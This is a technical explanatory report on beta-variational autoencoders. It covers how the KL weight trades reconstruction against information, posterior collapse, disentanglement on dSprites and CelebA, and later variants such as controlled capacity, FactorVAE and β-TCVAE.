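# Using a Beta-VAE to Encode Human-Readable Concepts

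## What a beta-VAE is and what it was meant to find

A beta-VAE, or β-VAE, is a neural network that compresses an input, usually an image, into a short vector of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that vector. Its designers hoped that each number would represent one property a person could name, such as an object's position, size or colour, even though the network trains on pixels without labels for those properties. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed it in *β-VAE* (2017). It differs from the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), only in multiplying one term of the training loss by a number, β.

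### One image through the model

The encoder is the half of the network that compresses the input. In the network that Higgins and colleagues used for black-and-white pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, such as a picture of a heart, the encoder passes the 4,096 pixel values through two layers of 1,200 units each. It then outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each of ten latent dimensions, the coordinates of the short vector. The encoder therefore represents the picture as a Gaussian distribution over codes rather than a single point. This distribution is called the per-input posterior and is written $q(z|x)$ for a picture $x$ and a latent vector $z$.

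The model then draws one latent vector from that Gaussian. In each dimension the draw is

$$z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon,$$

where ε is fresh noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Kingma and Welling wrote the draw this way because all the randomness then sits in ε, which does not depend on the network's weights, so gradient descent can adjust μ and σ as if sampling were an ordinary formula. The decoder, the other half of the network, takes the sampled vector and outputs, for each pixel, a probability that the pixel is white. The product of the probabilities it gives to the pixels' actual values is $p(x|z)$, and the higher the logarithm of that product, the better the reconstruction.

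With reconstruction as the only aim, training would tend to shrink σ towards zero and push the means far apart, so that no draw for one picture could pass for a draw for another. The loss therefore has a second term, which compares the per-input posterior with the prior $p(z)$. The prior is a fixed distribution, the same for every picture: here a standard Gaussian with independent dimensions. The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

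$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log q(z)-\log p(z)\right],$$

which is the average, over draws from $q$, of how much more probable the draw is under $q$ than under $p$, on a log scale. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). For Gaussians it has a closed form, which for one latent dimension is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right).$$

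If the encoder outputs μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.2 for the heart in some dimension, the KL penalty for that dimension is about 2.25 nats. If it outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1, the penalty is zero, but a dimension with those values for every picture carries no information about any of them.

### The two losses

The VAE loss comes from an ordinary statistical aim: make the observed images as probable as possible under the model. The probability of an image, $p(x)$, is an average of $p(x|z)$ over every latent vector the prior allows, and with a neural network as decoder nobody can compute that average exactly. Kingma and Welling got around this with an identity:

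$$\log p(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)).$$

The last term is the distance from the encoder's Gaussian to the true posterior $p(z|x)$, the distribution over codes that Bayes' rule gives for this image from the prior and the decoder. This distance is as hard to compute as $p(x)$, but it cannot be negative, so the rest of the right-hand side can never exceed $\log p(x)$. That remainder is called the evidence lower bound because statisticians call $p(x)$ the evidence. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, point out that raising the bound both makes the model fit the data better and brings the encoder closer to the true posterior.

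Training minimises the negative of the bound, so the standard VAE loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} = -\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] + D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)),$$

a reconstruction error plus a KL term. The β-VAE loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\beta} = -\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] + \beta\, D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

Setting β = 1 recovers the VAE. With β above 1, the negative of the loss is still a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, because the extra KL divergence it subtracts is never negative, but the bound is looser. For a given decoder, the best possible encoder is then a distribution proportional to $p(z)\,p(x|z)^{1/\beta}$, which gives the image less weight relative to the prior than the true posterior does.

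### β as the price of a constraint

Higgins and colleagues derived the weight β from a constrained problem: reconstruct the images as well as possible, subject to a limit $c$ on how much the posterior for each input can differ from the prior.

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)) < c$$

The textbook way to handle such a limit is to move it into the objective with a multiplier, which gives

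$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\left(D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)) - c\right).$$

The product βc does not depend on the network's weights. Dropping it leaves the β-VAE objective. (Read literally, the limit applies to every image separately, which would need a multiplier per image. A single β corresponds to a limit on the average over the dataset.)

The multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable reconstruction improves as the limit on KL divergence loosens. At β = 4, training settles where one more nat of KL divergence would improve reconstruction by about four nats, and the model discards any information that would improve it by less per nat. In practice, the user picks β, which determines the limit. Higgins and colleagues say the best β cannot be computed in advance because the right limit differs between datasets and architectures.

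The ordinary VAE, in which β is 1, solves the same constrained problem for a different value of $c$, so the derivation does not show that β should exceed 1. Higgins and colleagues introduce that claim separately, as a postulate.

### The hypothesis

The beta-VAE method models images as the output of a simulator whose inputs are generative factors, the variables that produced the data. Some of these factors are independent of one another. For example, a simulator that picks shape, colour and size separately can produce a small green apple, a small red one or a big green one. Other factors may depend on each other, and the method is not guaranteed to separate those. The latent vector needs at least as many dimensions as there are independent factors.

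Higgins and colleagues call a representation disentangled when single latent dimensions are sensitive to changes in single generative factors and relatively insensitive to changes in the others. They argue that a tight limit on the KL divergence, combined with the demand for good reconstruction, should push the model towards the most efficient code for the data. Because the prior has independent dimensions, matching it more closely also encourages independence in the code. The data came from at least some independent factors, so they hypothesise that "higher values of β should encourage learning a disentangled representation" of those factors.

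The last step is the most likely to fail, because a code can have independent dimensions without having one factor per dimension. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that principal component analysis, a classical linear method, yields components that need not line up with the factors. They say only that the alignment they saw in their own models is not guaranteed but very common in practice. A year later, *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018), by much the same group, still described the cause of this alignment as unknown before offering an explanation.

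### Factors and concepts

*beta-VAE: Learning Basic Visual Concepts with a Constrained Variational Framework* (2017) never defines "concept". The word comes from an earlier version of the work, *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), which was motivated by neuroscience. Infants' visual systems learn basic visual concepts in the first months of life without labels, and Higgins, Matthey and colleagues thought a network might do the same under similar pressures (little redundancy, independent components, smoothly changing input). Their main example of a concept was "objectness", the ability to tell where an unfamiliar thing is and how large it is without knowing what it is.

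In one test, an encoder trained on hearts, ovals and squares was given mushrooms, rectangles and triangles, and a linear map connected its codes to a decoder trained on the new shapes. With β = 4, the reconstructions had roughly the right position, size and rotation, though the shapes were somewhat mixed up. The average normalised pixel error was 0.42, against 0.93 for a model with β = 0. This is decent evidence that the code separates an object's position from its identity. It is weaker evidence for a large β, because the comparison model had no KL term, unlike an ordinary VAE.

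In this usage, a concept is roughly a generative factor that people find natural, and the 2017 paper assumes that the factors are interpretable. In this report, a concept means a property that people name and use. It may not match a generative factor, because people define categories for their own purposes. For example, astronomers sort radio galaxies into two Fanaroff–Riley classes by dividing the distance between a galaxy's brightest regions by its total length. A ratio below 0.5 is class I, and a ratio above 0.5 is class II. Alphonse and Scaife (2026), in *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy*, trained a β-VAE with β = 2.3 on images of radio galaxies and found that the class appeared as a gradual transition across the latent space, with no single dimension for it. This is not very surprising, because the class is a threshold on a continuous quantity.

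### dSprites and the latent traversal

To check whether a model has found the true factors, one has to know them. Higgins and colleagues therefore generated their own data, which Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) released as *dSprites*, describing it as a "unit test" for disentanglement. Each image shows one white shape on a black background. There are 3 shapes (square, ellipse, heart), 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical ones, and every combination appears exactly once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. (Matthey and colleagues also list colour as a sixth factor, but it is always white.)

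This is about as favourable a case as one could build for the hypothesis. The factors are exactly independent, there is no noise, and images with neighbouring factor values differ by as few pixels as possible. When Higgins and colleagues removed some of the factor values so that neighbouring images differed more, disentanglement fell.

A latent traversal is the usual way to see what a latent dimension does. One encodes a seed image, then sets a single dimension to a series of values, typically from −3 to 3 (three standard deviations either side of the prior's mean), while holding the others fixed. One then decodes each altered vector and places the images in a row. If the shape moves from left to right along the row and nothing else changes, the dimension appears to encode horizontal position. If the shape also grows, the dimension mixes two factors. If all the images look the same, the dimension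 is inactive.

Burgess and colleagues trained a beta-VAE on images of a single blurred dot that varied only in its two coordinates. At β = 150, the model used two dimensions for position. At β = 1, it spread position over four, and a small change in one dimension sometimes made the dot jump or produced two dots. On the dSprites dataset, with β = 4 and ten latent dimensions, Higgins and colleagues found one dimension for horizontal position, one for vertical position, one for size and two for rotation, but they name none for shape.

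A traversal has limits as evidence. It shows what the decoder does with codes the experimenter set by hand, starting from one image, and a person then names the result. A row that looks clean for one starting image may look less clean for another.

### Faces and chairs

What drew attention to the method was that such rows also looked good on pictures far messier than dSprites. On CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, Higgins and colleagues set β = 250 and showed separate dimensions for the direction the head faces, for emotion and for hair style. In the ordinary VAE, turning the head also changed the expression, the glasses and the apparent gender. On images of 3D chair models, with β = 5, they found dimensions for the chair's orientation, its width and the style of its legs, and the decoder could put an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination absent from the training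 images. The dataset had labels for orientation but none for width or leg style, and the β-VAE used no labels at all. (The 250 and the 5 are not on a common scale: what counts as a large β depends on the image size, the number of latent dimensions and the form of the decoder's output.)

The beta-VAE's reconstructions were somewhat blurrier, but it scored far higher than the ordinary VAE on dSprites. The pictures call for some caution because of how they are selected. When labels are lacking, Higgins and colleagues recommend choosing β by looking at the traversals, so a row selected this way shows that training can produce a clean dimension, not how often it does. Some of the dimensions they displayed also did not match a single concept. In one CelebA row, age and gender change together, from an elderly man to a younger woman.

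## What the KL weight does to each latent dimension

The KL divergence in the loss is a sum over latent dimensions. For a given input, each dimension adds $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2+\sigma^2-\ln\sigma^2-1)$ nats. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, that is about 3.8 nats, of which 2 come from the mean's distance from zero and 1.8 from the narrowness of the Gaussian. At β = 4, using the dimension this way lowers the loss only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than 15 nats.

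### Each dimension as a noisy channel

Burgess and colleagues treat the latent dimensions as separate noisy channels, where μ is the signal and σ is the size of the noise. Two images can be distinguished in a dimension only if the gap between their means is larger than the noise. A dimension can therefore carry more information if the means spread out or σ shrinks, but both changes increase the KL term.

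The arithmetic is simplest when the draws for the whole dataset, taken together, match the prior. Suppose σ is the same for every image and the means follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 − σ². The average cost is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left((1-\sigma^2)+\sigma^2-\ln\sigma^2-1\right) = -\ln\sigma,$$

which is also Shannon's formula for the information that a Gaussian channel with this much signal and noise carries. At σ = 0.1 it comes to 2.3 nats, enough to tell roughly ten values apart, and each further halving of σ costs another 0.69 nats. When the draws do not match the prior, the average KL divergence is larger than the information carried, so in general it is only an upper bound. β is the price per nat.

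### A linear example

The effect of the KL weight on a latent dimension is easiest to see in a linear Gaussian model. In this example, the data vary along four independent directions (the principal components), with variances 9, 4, 1 and 0.25. The decoder is linear, with Gaussian noise of fixed variance $\sigma_x^2 = 0.1$ on its output. The subscript distinguishes this noise from the encoder's σ. The reconstruction term is then the squared error divided by $2\sigma_x^2$, plus a constant.

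Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, gives the best accuracy that a limited amount of information can buy. For a Gaussian quantity of variance λ, a code carrying R nats can reduce the mean squared error from λ to $\lambda e^{-2R}$ and no further. The loss for one direction is therefore

$$\frac{\lambda e^{-2R}}{2\sigma_x^2} + \beta R.$$

At R = 0, a little information improves the reconstruction by $\lambda/\sigma_x^2$ nats for each nat spent. If that is less than β, the direction is not worth encoding and its latent dimension stays inactive. If it is more, R grows until the return has fallen to β, which happens at

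$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\lambda}{\beta\sigma_x^2}.$$

| Variance λ | Nats at β = 1 | Nats at β = 4 | Inactive once β reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.25 | 1.56 | 90 |
| 4 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 40 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.46 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0 | 2.5 |

Raising β from 1 to 4 removes 0.69 nats (½ ln 4) from every direction that carried at least that much. The weakest direction carried only 0.46 nats, so it drops out. In the three that remain, the squared error rises from 0.1 to 0.4 whatever their variance, because the error in an active direction always equals $\beta\sigma_x^2$. This is a fair model of the blurring that a large β causes in images. The code keeps the large differences between images, though less precisely, and loses the small ones. Higgins and colleagues likewise report that a higher β can make the model lose some factors, particularly those that change few pixels.

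β and the noise variance appear in these formulas only as a product. With fixed Gaussian noise, a β-VAE at β = 4 is just an ordinary VAE that assumes four times as much noise in the pixels.

### Posterior collapse

*Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) analyses this linear model at β = 1 and gets the same numbers from a different derivation. It shows that the linear VAE has the same best solution as probabilistic principal component analysis, a classical model with an exact likelihood. In that solution, the decoder's weights for a direction have length $\sqrt{\lambda-\sigma_x^2}$ and the encoder's variance is $\sigma_x^2/\lambda$. The first expression has no real value when λ is below the noise variance $\sigma_x^2$, and minus half the logarithm of the second is the number of nats in the table. The paper also notes that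 changing β is equivalent to changing the noise variance, and extends this result to deep networks with Gaussian decoders, provided the learning rate changes as well.

Most earlier work attributed posterior collapse, in which some or all latent dimensions become inactive, to the KL term. The paper disputes this. In the linear case, the exact likelihood, which contains no KL term, leads to the same collapsed solutions if the assumed noise is too large, because the model can then treat small variations as noise. The linear analysis also does not support the idea that a large β separates the directions better. At the best solution, each active dimension follows a single principal component at both β = 1 and β = 4, and the larger value only removes information.

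Deep networks roughly follow the linear theory. Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 latent dimensions on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and counted a dimension as collapsed if its KL divergence was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of the inputs. About 90% of the dimensions collapsed with the noise variance fixed at 10, 27% at 1, 3% at 0.1, and none at 0.01. The trend on CelebA was similar but less regular, with 81% collapsed at 10, 2.5% at 1, 33% at 0.1, and none below that.

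The linear theory does worse when the network also learns the noise variance. On MNIST, the learned variance ended between about 1.2 and 1.3 regardless of its starting value, but the share of collapsed dimensions still ranged from 23% to 74%. Collapse was highest in the runs that started at a variance of 10. So a deep model can fail to recover dimensions that collapsed early in training, and the final noise variance (or, presumably, the final β) does not fully determine how many dimensions are active.

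Having fewer active dimensions does not necessarily make them more readable. In *Disentangling Variational Autoencoders*, Pastrana (2022) trained ten-dimensional β-VAEs on MNIST with β from 1 to 20. At β = 10, moving along four of the dimensions changed nothing in the image. Moving along one of the others turned an 8 into a 6 at one end and a 3 at the other, so that dimension did not appear to encode a single property of a digit. At β = 20, the reconstructed digits were unrecognisable.

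Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs*, find that the influence of the KL penalty does not fade as the dataset grows, unlike that of most penalties. The loss adds the penalty for every image, so both of its terms grow with the dataset. They studied a linear VAE with fixed decoder noise on data containing a few strong directions and a lot of background noise. For a large β, the model recovers nothing of the strong directions until the dataset reaches a certain size. That size increases with β, and beyond a threshold no amount of data is enough. In the four-direction example the threshold is 90, the point at which the strongest direction goes inactive. Their derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous, but they report that nonlinear VAEs behave the same way on real datasets.

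### The order in which factors enter the code

Images have no single number like λ for each factor, but we can still compare factors by how much one nat of information about each improves the reconstruction. On dSprites, the improvement should be largest for position. Drawing a shape a few pixels from its true place gets most of its edge wrong, so the pixel-by-pixel likelihood drops sharply. A small error in the angle affects far fewer pixels.

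Burgess and colleagues tested this with a simplified model that received the true factors of each dSprites image, so it did not have to discover them. The model multiplied each factor by a learned scale, added noise of a learned size, and passed the results to a decoder that generated the image. During training, they raised the total KL divergence from 0.5 to 25 nats and measured how much of it each factor received.

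Below 5 nats, all of the KL went to horizontal and vertical position, in equal shares. At 3.1 nats, the reconstructions were blurs in the right place. Size began to receive a share at around 6 nats and was visible in the reconstructions at 7.3. The reconstructions had the right shape at 15.4 nats and the right rotation at 23.8, by which point they looked almost identical to the originals.

The order agrees with the linear case, and it is good evidence about which information first reduces reconstruction error by more than it adds to the weighted KL penalty. It doesn't show whether a network given only pixels would find these factors, because each factor had its own channel from the start and the model could not have mixed them. The KL totals can also exceed the amount of information about the image. dSprites has 737,280 images, so identifying one takes ln 737,280, or 13.5 nats. When the KL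 divergence is 23.8 nats, the excess comes from the gap between the prior and the distribution of the noisy factors over the whole dataset.

Burgess and colleagues then turned the same device into a training method for the β-VAE itself. The controlled-capacity loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{C} = -\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] + \gamma\,\left|D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)) - C\right|,$$

where C is a target in nats and γ is a weight large enough (they used 1,000) to hold the KL divergence close to it. Whereas β sets a price and leaves the quantity of information to follow, this loss sets the quantity. For dSprites they raised C steadily from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps, and for CelebA to 50. The hope was that the network would give position its own dimensions while nothing else was worth encoding, and then keep them as size, shape and rotation came in.

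On a coloured version of dSprites, the traversals show one dimension each for vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape and rotation, three for colour, and two that are inactive. The reconstructions are hard to tell from the originals by eye, which a fixed large β does not allow. The result is attractive, but the evidence is traversals rather than scores over many training runs, and someone still has to choose the final C.

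### Too little capacity and too much

Higgins and colleagues found that their disentanglement score first rises with β and then falls. To compare where the peak falls across models, they multiply β by the number of latent dimensions and divide it by the number of pixel values. On that scale, their β of 4 for dSprites becomes about 0.01 and their β of 250 for CelebA becomes about 0.65, so the two are still far apart. Dividing by the number of pixel values is reasonable, since a factor that changes every pixel produces more squared error in a larger image. Even after the adjustment, models with more latent dimensions needed a larger β.

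They attribute the score's fall at high β to a shortage of capacity. If the code can't hold all the factors, the model has to compress several together, which entangles them. The linear example and the capacity experiment suggest instead that factors drop out one at a time and leave the remaining dimensions unchanged. At β = 50 the linear example has one active dimension, and it still follows one direction. The score would fall in either case, because a factor that has dropped out can't be read from the code. The score's rise at moderately large β has no counterpart in the linear example, so whatever separates the factors there must depend on the decoder being nonlinear or on how training proceeds.

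*Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (Vu, Wan and Wei, 2026) examines why disentanglement scores fall at high β. Two common scores, MIG and SAP, measure how much better the best latent dimension predicts a factor than the second-best does. If no dimension predicts anything, both scores go to zero. A low score at high β may therefore mean that the code carries no information about the factors, rather than that it mixes them together.

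In their main theorem, they prove the stronger result that training a linear VAE with any β above 1 removes all the information from the code. At first sight this contradicts the table above, where three directions are still active at β = 4.

The difference lies in the decoder's noise. The table fixes it at 0.1, whereas Vu and colleagues let the model learn a full noise covariance, which amounts to a separate noise variance for every direction. A short calculation for one direction shows why this matters. If the squared error is D and the noise variance is s, the reconstruction term is

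$$\frac{D}{2s}+\tfrac{1}{2}\ln s$$

plus a constant. The best s equals D, which leaves ½ ln D. Since D is at best $\lambda e^{-2R}$, the whole loss becomes

$$\text{constant} - R + \beta R = \text{constant} + (\beta-1)R.$$

One nat of information now improves the reconstruction by exactly one nat, in every direction and at every R. At β = 1, encoding more therefore makes no difference to the objective. When β is above 1, the best R is zero, and the decoder treats all the variation as noise. With fixed noise, the first nat improves the reconstruction by much more than one nat (90 times as much for the strongest direction), which is why those dimensions survive. The theorem and the table are both correct because they describe different models.

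A decoder with a single learned variance, shared by all pixels, falls in between. To stay active, a direction must have a variance greater than β times the average error that remains across all directions. Most real images vary a lot in a few directions and very little in thousands of others, so that average is small and many directions can stay active even when β is well above 1.

Vu and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated data with 100 observed variables, 5 factors and 10 latent dimensions, in 50 runs per setting. Above β = 1, the SAP score fell abruptly to zero, both when they iterated the equations and when they trained by gradient descent. They then trained convolutional β-VAEs with 15 latent dimensions on the image datasets dSprites, Shapes3D (rendered scenes with a coloured object) and MPI3D-real (photographs of objects on a robot arm), using eight values of β from 1 to 256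 and ten random seeds per value. On all three datasets, MIG and SAP peaked at an intermediate β and fell at large values, most noticeably on MPI3D-real.

The decline was gradual, with no sudden drop above β = 1. This is expected because the theorem does not apply to these networks, whose Bernoulli decoders output a probability for each pixel value and so have no separate noise variance to learn. The image results better fit the fixed-noise account, in which factors drop out as β passes their thresholds.

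### An added reconstruction term

As a remedy, Vu and colleagues study the λβ-VAE, which adds a plain squared-error term to the β-VAE loss. They call its weight λ; to keep it apart from the variances, call it w:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda\beta} = \mathcal{L}_{\beta} + w\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The model cannot discount this term by raising its noise estimate, so a finite threshold returns. Working through the linear case, a direction of variance λ stays active if 2wλ is greater than β − 1. At β = 32, a direction of variance 1 needs w above 15.5.

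In the image experiments, each network was trained as an ordinary β-VAE for 150,000 steps and then for another 50,000 with the new term added, with w between 4 and 32. The reconstructions improved, and MIG and SAP no longer declined at values of β where they had before.

It is less clear that the extra reconstruction term gives independent controls for separating factors and keeping information, as Vu and colleagues propose. For a decoder with fixed Gaussian noise, adding the term is equivalent to dividing β by $1+2w\sigma_x^2$, apart from the overall scale of the loss. Some of the benefit at β = 128, for example, may therefore come from effectively lowering β. The equivalence is not exact for the Bernoulli decoders used in the experiments, and training under strong KL pressure before relaxing it may also help, as slowly raising C is supposed to. A convincing test would compare the λβ-VAE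 with the best plain β-VAE trained on the same two-stage schedule. Vu and colleagues also say that keeping information in the code does not guarantee that its dimensions match the true factors.

### Learning β, or training with many values

Because the best β differs between datasets, finding it usually means training many models. Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural (2025), in *L-VAE*, make the balance part of what the network learns. Their loss is

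$$\frac{\text{reconstruction error}}{\sigma_0^2}+\frac{D_{KL}}{\sigma_1^2}+\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2,$$

with σ₀ and σ₁ trained alongside the other weights, and the ratio σ₀²/σ₁² plays the part of β. It came out at 1.39 on dSprites, 1.05 on MPI3D, 2.34 on Falcor3D (a living room under varying light) and 0.95 on Isaac3D (a robot arm in a kitchen).

This loss has no term for disentanglement. If σ₀ and σ₁ settle at their best values, σ₀² is the square root of the reconstruction error and σ₁² is the square root of the KL divergence, so the learned β is the square root of the ratio of reconstruction error to KL divergence. That would explain why β is highest on Falcor3D, where the reconstruction error was about 98, and lowest on Isaac3D, where it was about 13. This β keeps the two terms comparable in size, which may be a sensible default, but there is no particular reason for it to be at the top of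 the inverted U.

The scores are consistent with that. On dSprites, L-VAE matched the MIG of a β-VAE with β = 2 (0.30) and had a lower reconstruction error (21 against 25). On Isaac3D, the β-VAE had the better MIG (0.22 against 0.17), and on Falcor3D the β-VAE was at least as good on all six disentanglement measures. L-VAE also still needs labels, because Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues chose the stopping point and other settings using a disentanglement score that requires the true factors.

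ControlVAE, like the controlled-capacity loss, aims for a fixed KL divergence. It adjusts β during training to stay at the target, which was 18 nats in their comparisons. It had the best MIG of any method on dSprites (0.34) but fell behind on MPI3D and Isaac3D with the same target, which suggests that the right target is no easier to guess than the right β. The σ-VAE learns the decoder's noise and leaves the KL term unweighted. Its reconstruction error on MPI3D was 5.4, against 10.8 for the next best method, but its MIG was only 0.03.

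Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues also found that on MPI3D and Isaac3D, a β below 1 often gave better disentanglement scores than a β above 1. The original postulate that β should exceed 1 has a definite meaning only for a fixed noise variance, so this result does not clearly contradict it. They used plain squared error for reconstruction, which amounts to assuming a noise variance of ½. With a different assumed variance, the same models would have a different β.

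Another response is to avoid picking a single β. In *Denoising Multi-β VAE*, Uppal, Takida and colleagues (2025) train one network over a range of β values, giving the encoder and decoder the current β as an extra input. They weight the reconstruction term by 1 − β and the KL term by β, so 0.5 corresponds to an ordinary VAE and 0.8 to β = 4 in the usual weighting. A diffusion model, a network that generates data by removing noise in small steps, then converts a code made at high β into the kind made at β = 0, which the decoder turns into a sharp image. Bae and colleagues and Collins and colleagues had earlier trained VAEs over many values of β, but without this diffusion step.

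On CelebA, this method scored 0.378 on a disentanglement measure for yes-or-no attributes, against 0.088 for a standard β-VAE. Its FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, was 17.9 against 99.8. On three simpler datasets, Uppal and colleagues had the best average MIG on one and the second-best on two, with margins smaller than the variation between runs. The gain is therefore mostly in image quality. The diffusion model fills in plausible detail but cannot recover what the high-β code has lost about a particular face, and its images are closer to the originals when the code is made at a lower β.

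## Which latent variables become independent

Whether a large β turns the latent space into an uncorrelated Gaussian depends on which distribution of latent vectors one means.

### Three distributions over codes

The posterior for each input is an uncorrelated Gaussian at every β, including zero. The encoder outputs no covariances between latent dimensions, so the noise in one dimension is independent of the noise in another. This independence does not determine how the codes of different images relate to each other.

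The aggregate posterior is the distribution of sampled codes over the whole dataset of N images:

$$q(z)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}q(z|x_n).$$

To sample from the aggregate posterior, one picks an image at random, encodes it and adds the encoder's noise. For dSprites, the aggregate posterior is a mixture of 737,280 Gaussians, one per image, and it can have almost any form. If the encoder gave large shapes a high value in two dimensions, those dimensions would be correlated in the aggregate posterior, even though they are uncorrelated within each Gaussian. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, want the dimensions of the aggregate posterior to be independent because they assume that the factors behind the data vary independently.

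The mean representation leaves the noise out, and it is what people normally use as the code once training is over. Its covariance matrix has a simple relation to that of the sampled codes:

$$\text{Cov}[z]=\text{Cov}[\mu]+\mathbb{E}[\text{diag}(\sigma^2)].$$

The last matrix is diagonal, so the noise adds to the variance of each dimension without changing the covariances between them. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, so two dimensions cannot be more strongly correlated in the samples than in the means.

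### Uncorrelated but dependent

Two latent dimensions can have zero correlation without being independent. Let $z_1$ be a standard Gaussian, and let $z_2$ equal $z_1$ or $-z_1$ based on an independent fair coin flip. Then $z_2$ is also a standard Gaussian, and the correlation is zero because the two cases cancel. But if $z_1$ is 2, $z_2$ can only be 2 or −2. Zero correlation implies independence when the variables are jointly Gaussian, but these are not, because their values lie on two crossing lines.

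Total correlation measures dependence of any kind. It is the KL divergence from the joint distribution to the product of its marginals,

$$TC(z)=D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big),$$

and is zero only if the dimensions are independent. It is hard to compute, so researchers often fit a Gaussian to the codes and use the formula for that Gaussian:

$$TC=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_j \ln \text{Cov}_{jj}-\ln\det\text{Cov}\Big).$$

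For two dimensions with correlation ρ, this is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$. The formula uses only correlations, so it gives zero in the coin-flip example, where the true total correlation is infinite. It also ignores scale, so a dimension whose values barely vary counts as much as one whose values vary widely.

### What the average KL divergence contains

The β-VAE loss compares the posterior for each image with the prior and never looks at the aggregate posterior directly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, worked out what the comparison amounts to over a whole dataset. For one image $x$ and one draw $z$, the log ratio inside the KL divergence can be written as

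$$\log\frac{q(z|x)}{p(z)}=\log\frac{q(z|x)}{q(z)}+\log\frac{q(z)}{\prod_j q(z_j)}+\sum_j\log\frac{q(z_j)}{p(z_j)}.$$

The extra terms cancel, and the last part is a sum because the prior is a product over dimensions. Averaging over images and draws gives

$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL}(q(z|x)\|p(z))=I(x;z)+TC(z)+\sum_j D_{KL}(q(z_j)\|p(z_j)).$$

Here $I(x;z)$ is the mutual information between input and code, which measures how much knowing a sampled code reduces uncertainty about which image it came from. The total correlation is computed for the aggregate posterior. The final sum measures how far each dimension's marginal distribution over the whole dataset is from a standard Gaussian.

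Raising β increases the penalty on all of these terms together. Kim and Mnih, who use a two-part version of the split, attribute the β-VAE's poorer reconstructions to the heavier penalty on mutual information. If every dimension is inactive, the aggregate posterior is exactly a Gaussian with independent dimensions, but the code carries no information about the input. This is why Kim and Mnih call a low total correlation necessary but not sufficient for disentangling.

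The "uncorrelated Gaussian" is guaranteed only for a model that has collapsed completely. In a model that still encodes something, the dimensions carrying information need not be Gaussian, in either the means or the samples. Bonheme and Grzes (2021) point this out in *Be More Active!*, where they plot the dimensions of a β-VAE trained on dSprites at β = 8.

For example, suppose the means of two latent dimensions are jointly Gaussian, each with variance 0.2, and have a correlation of 0.8. Adding independent noise of variance 0.8 to each gives sampled codes with variance 1, so each dimension matches the prior, and a correlation of 0.16. The average KL divergence of 0.223 nats splits into 0.210 of mutual information, 0.013 of total correlation, and zero mismatch between the individual dimensions and the prior.

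If the encoder removed the correlation and kept the variances, the KL divergence would not change, because it is a sum of separate terms, one for each dimension. All 0.223 nats would then be information about the image. Total correlation is in this sense the wasted part of the KL divergence, and the incentive to remove it is the better reconstruction that the saved nats allow. A large β strengthens this incentive, but in this example only 0.013 nats can be saved, equivalent to about 0.05 in the loss at β = 4.

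### Penalising total correlation alone

If independence is the aim and the loss of information is a side effect, the obvious remedy is to raise the price of total correlation and leave the rest alone. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE and Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE both do this, and the two groups arrived at it independently. The FactorVAE loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Factor}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}+\gamma\,TC(z).$$

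The β-TCVAE loss weights total correlation by β and every other term by 1. The ordinary VAE loss already contains total correlation once, so this is the same loss with γ = β − 1.

The methods differ in how they estimate the penalty. Computing $q(z)$ for a single code requires a pass through the whole dataset, which is too slow to do at each training step. Kim and Mnih instead take a batch of sampled codes and shuffle the values of each dimension separately across the batch, which removes any dependence between dimensions but keeps each dimension's distribution. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones. If it outputs a probability $D$ that a code is real, then $\ln\frac{D}{1-D}$ estimates the log ratio inside the total correlation, and averaging this over real codes estimates the total correlation. For example, a probability of 0.73 corresponds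 to about 1 nat. Kim and Mnih trained the discriminator alongside the VAE and found this stable with batches of 64 ten-dimensional codes.

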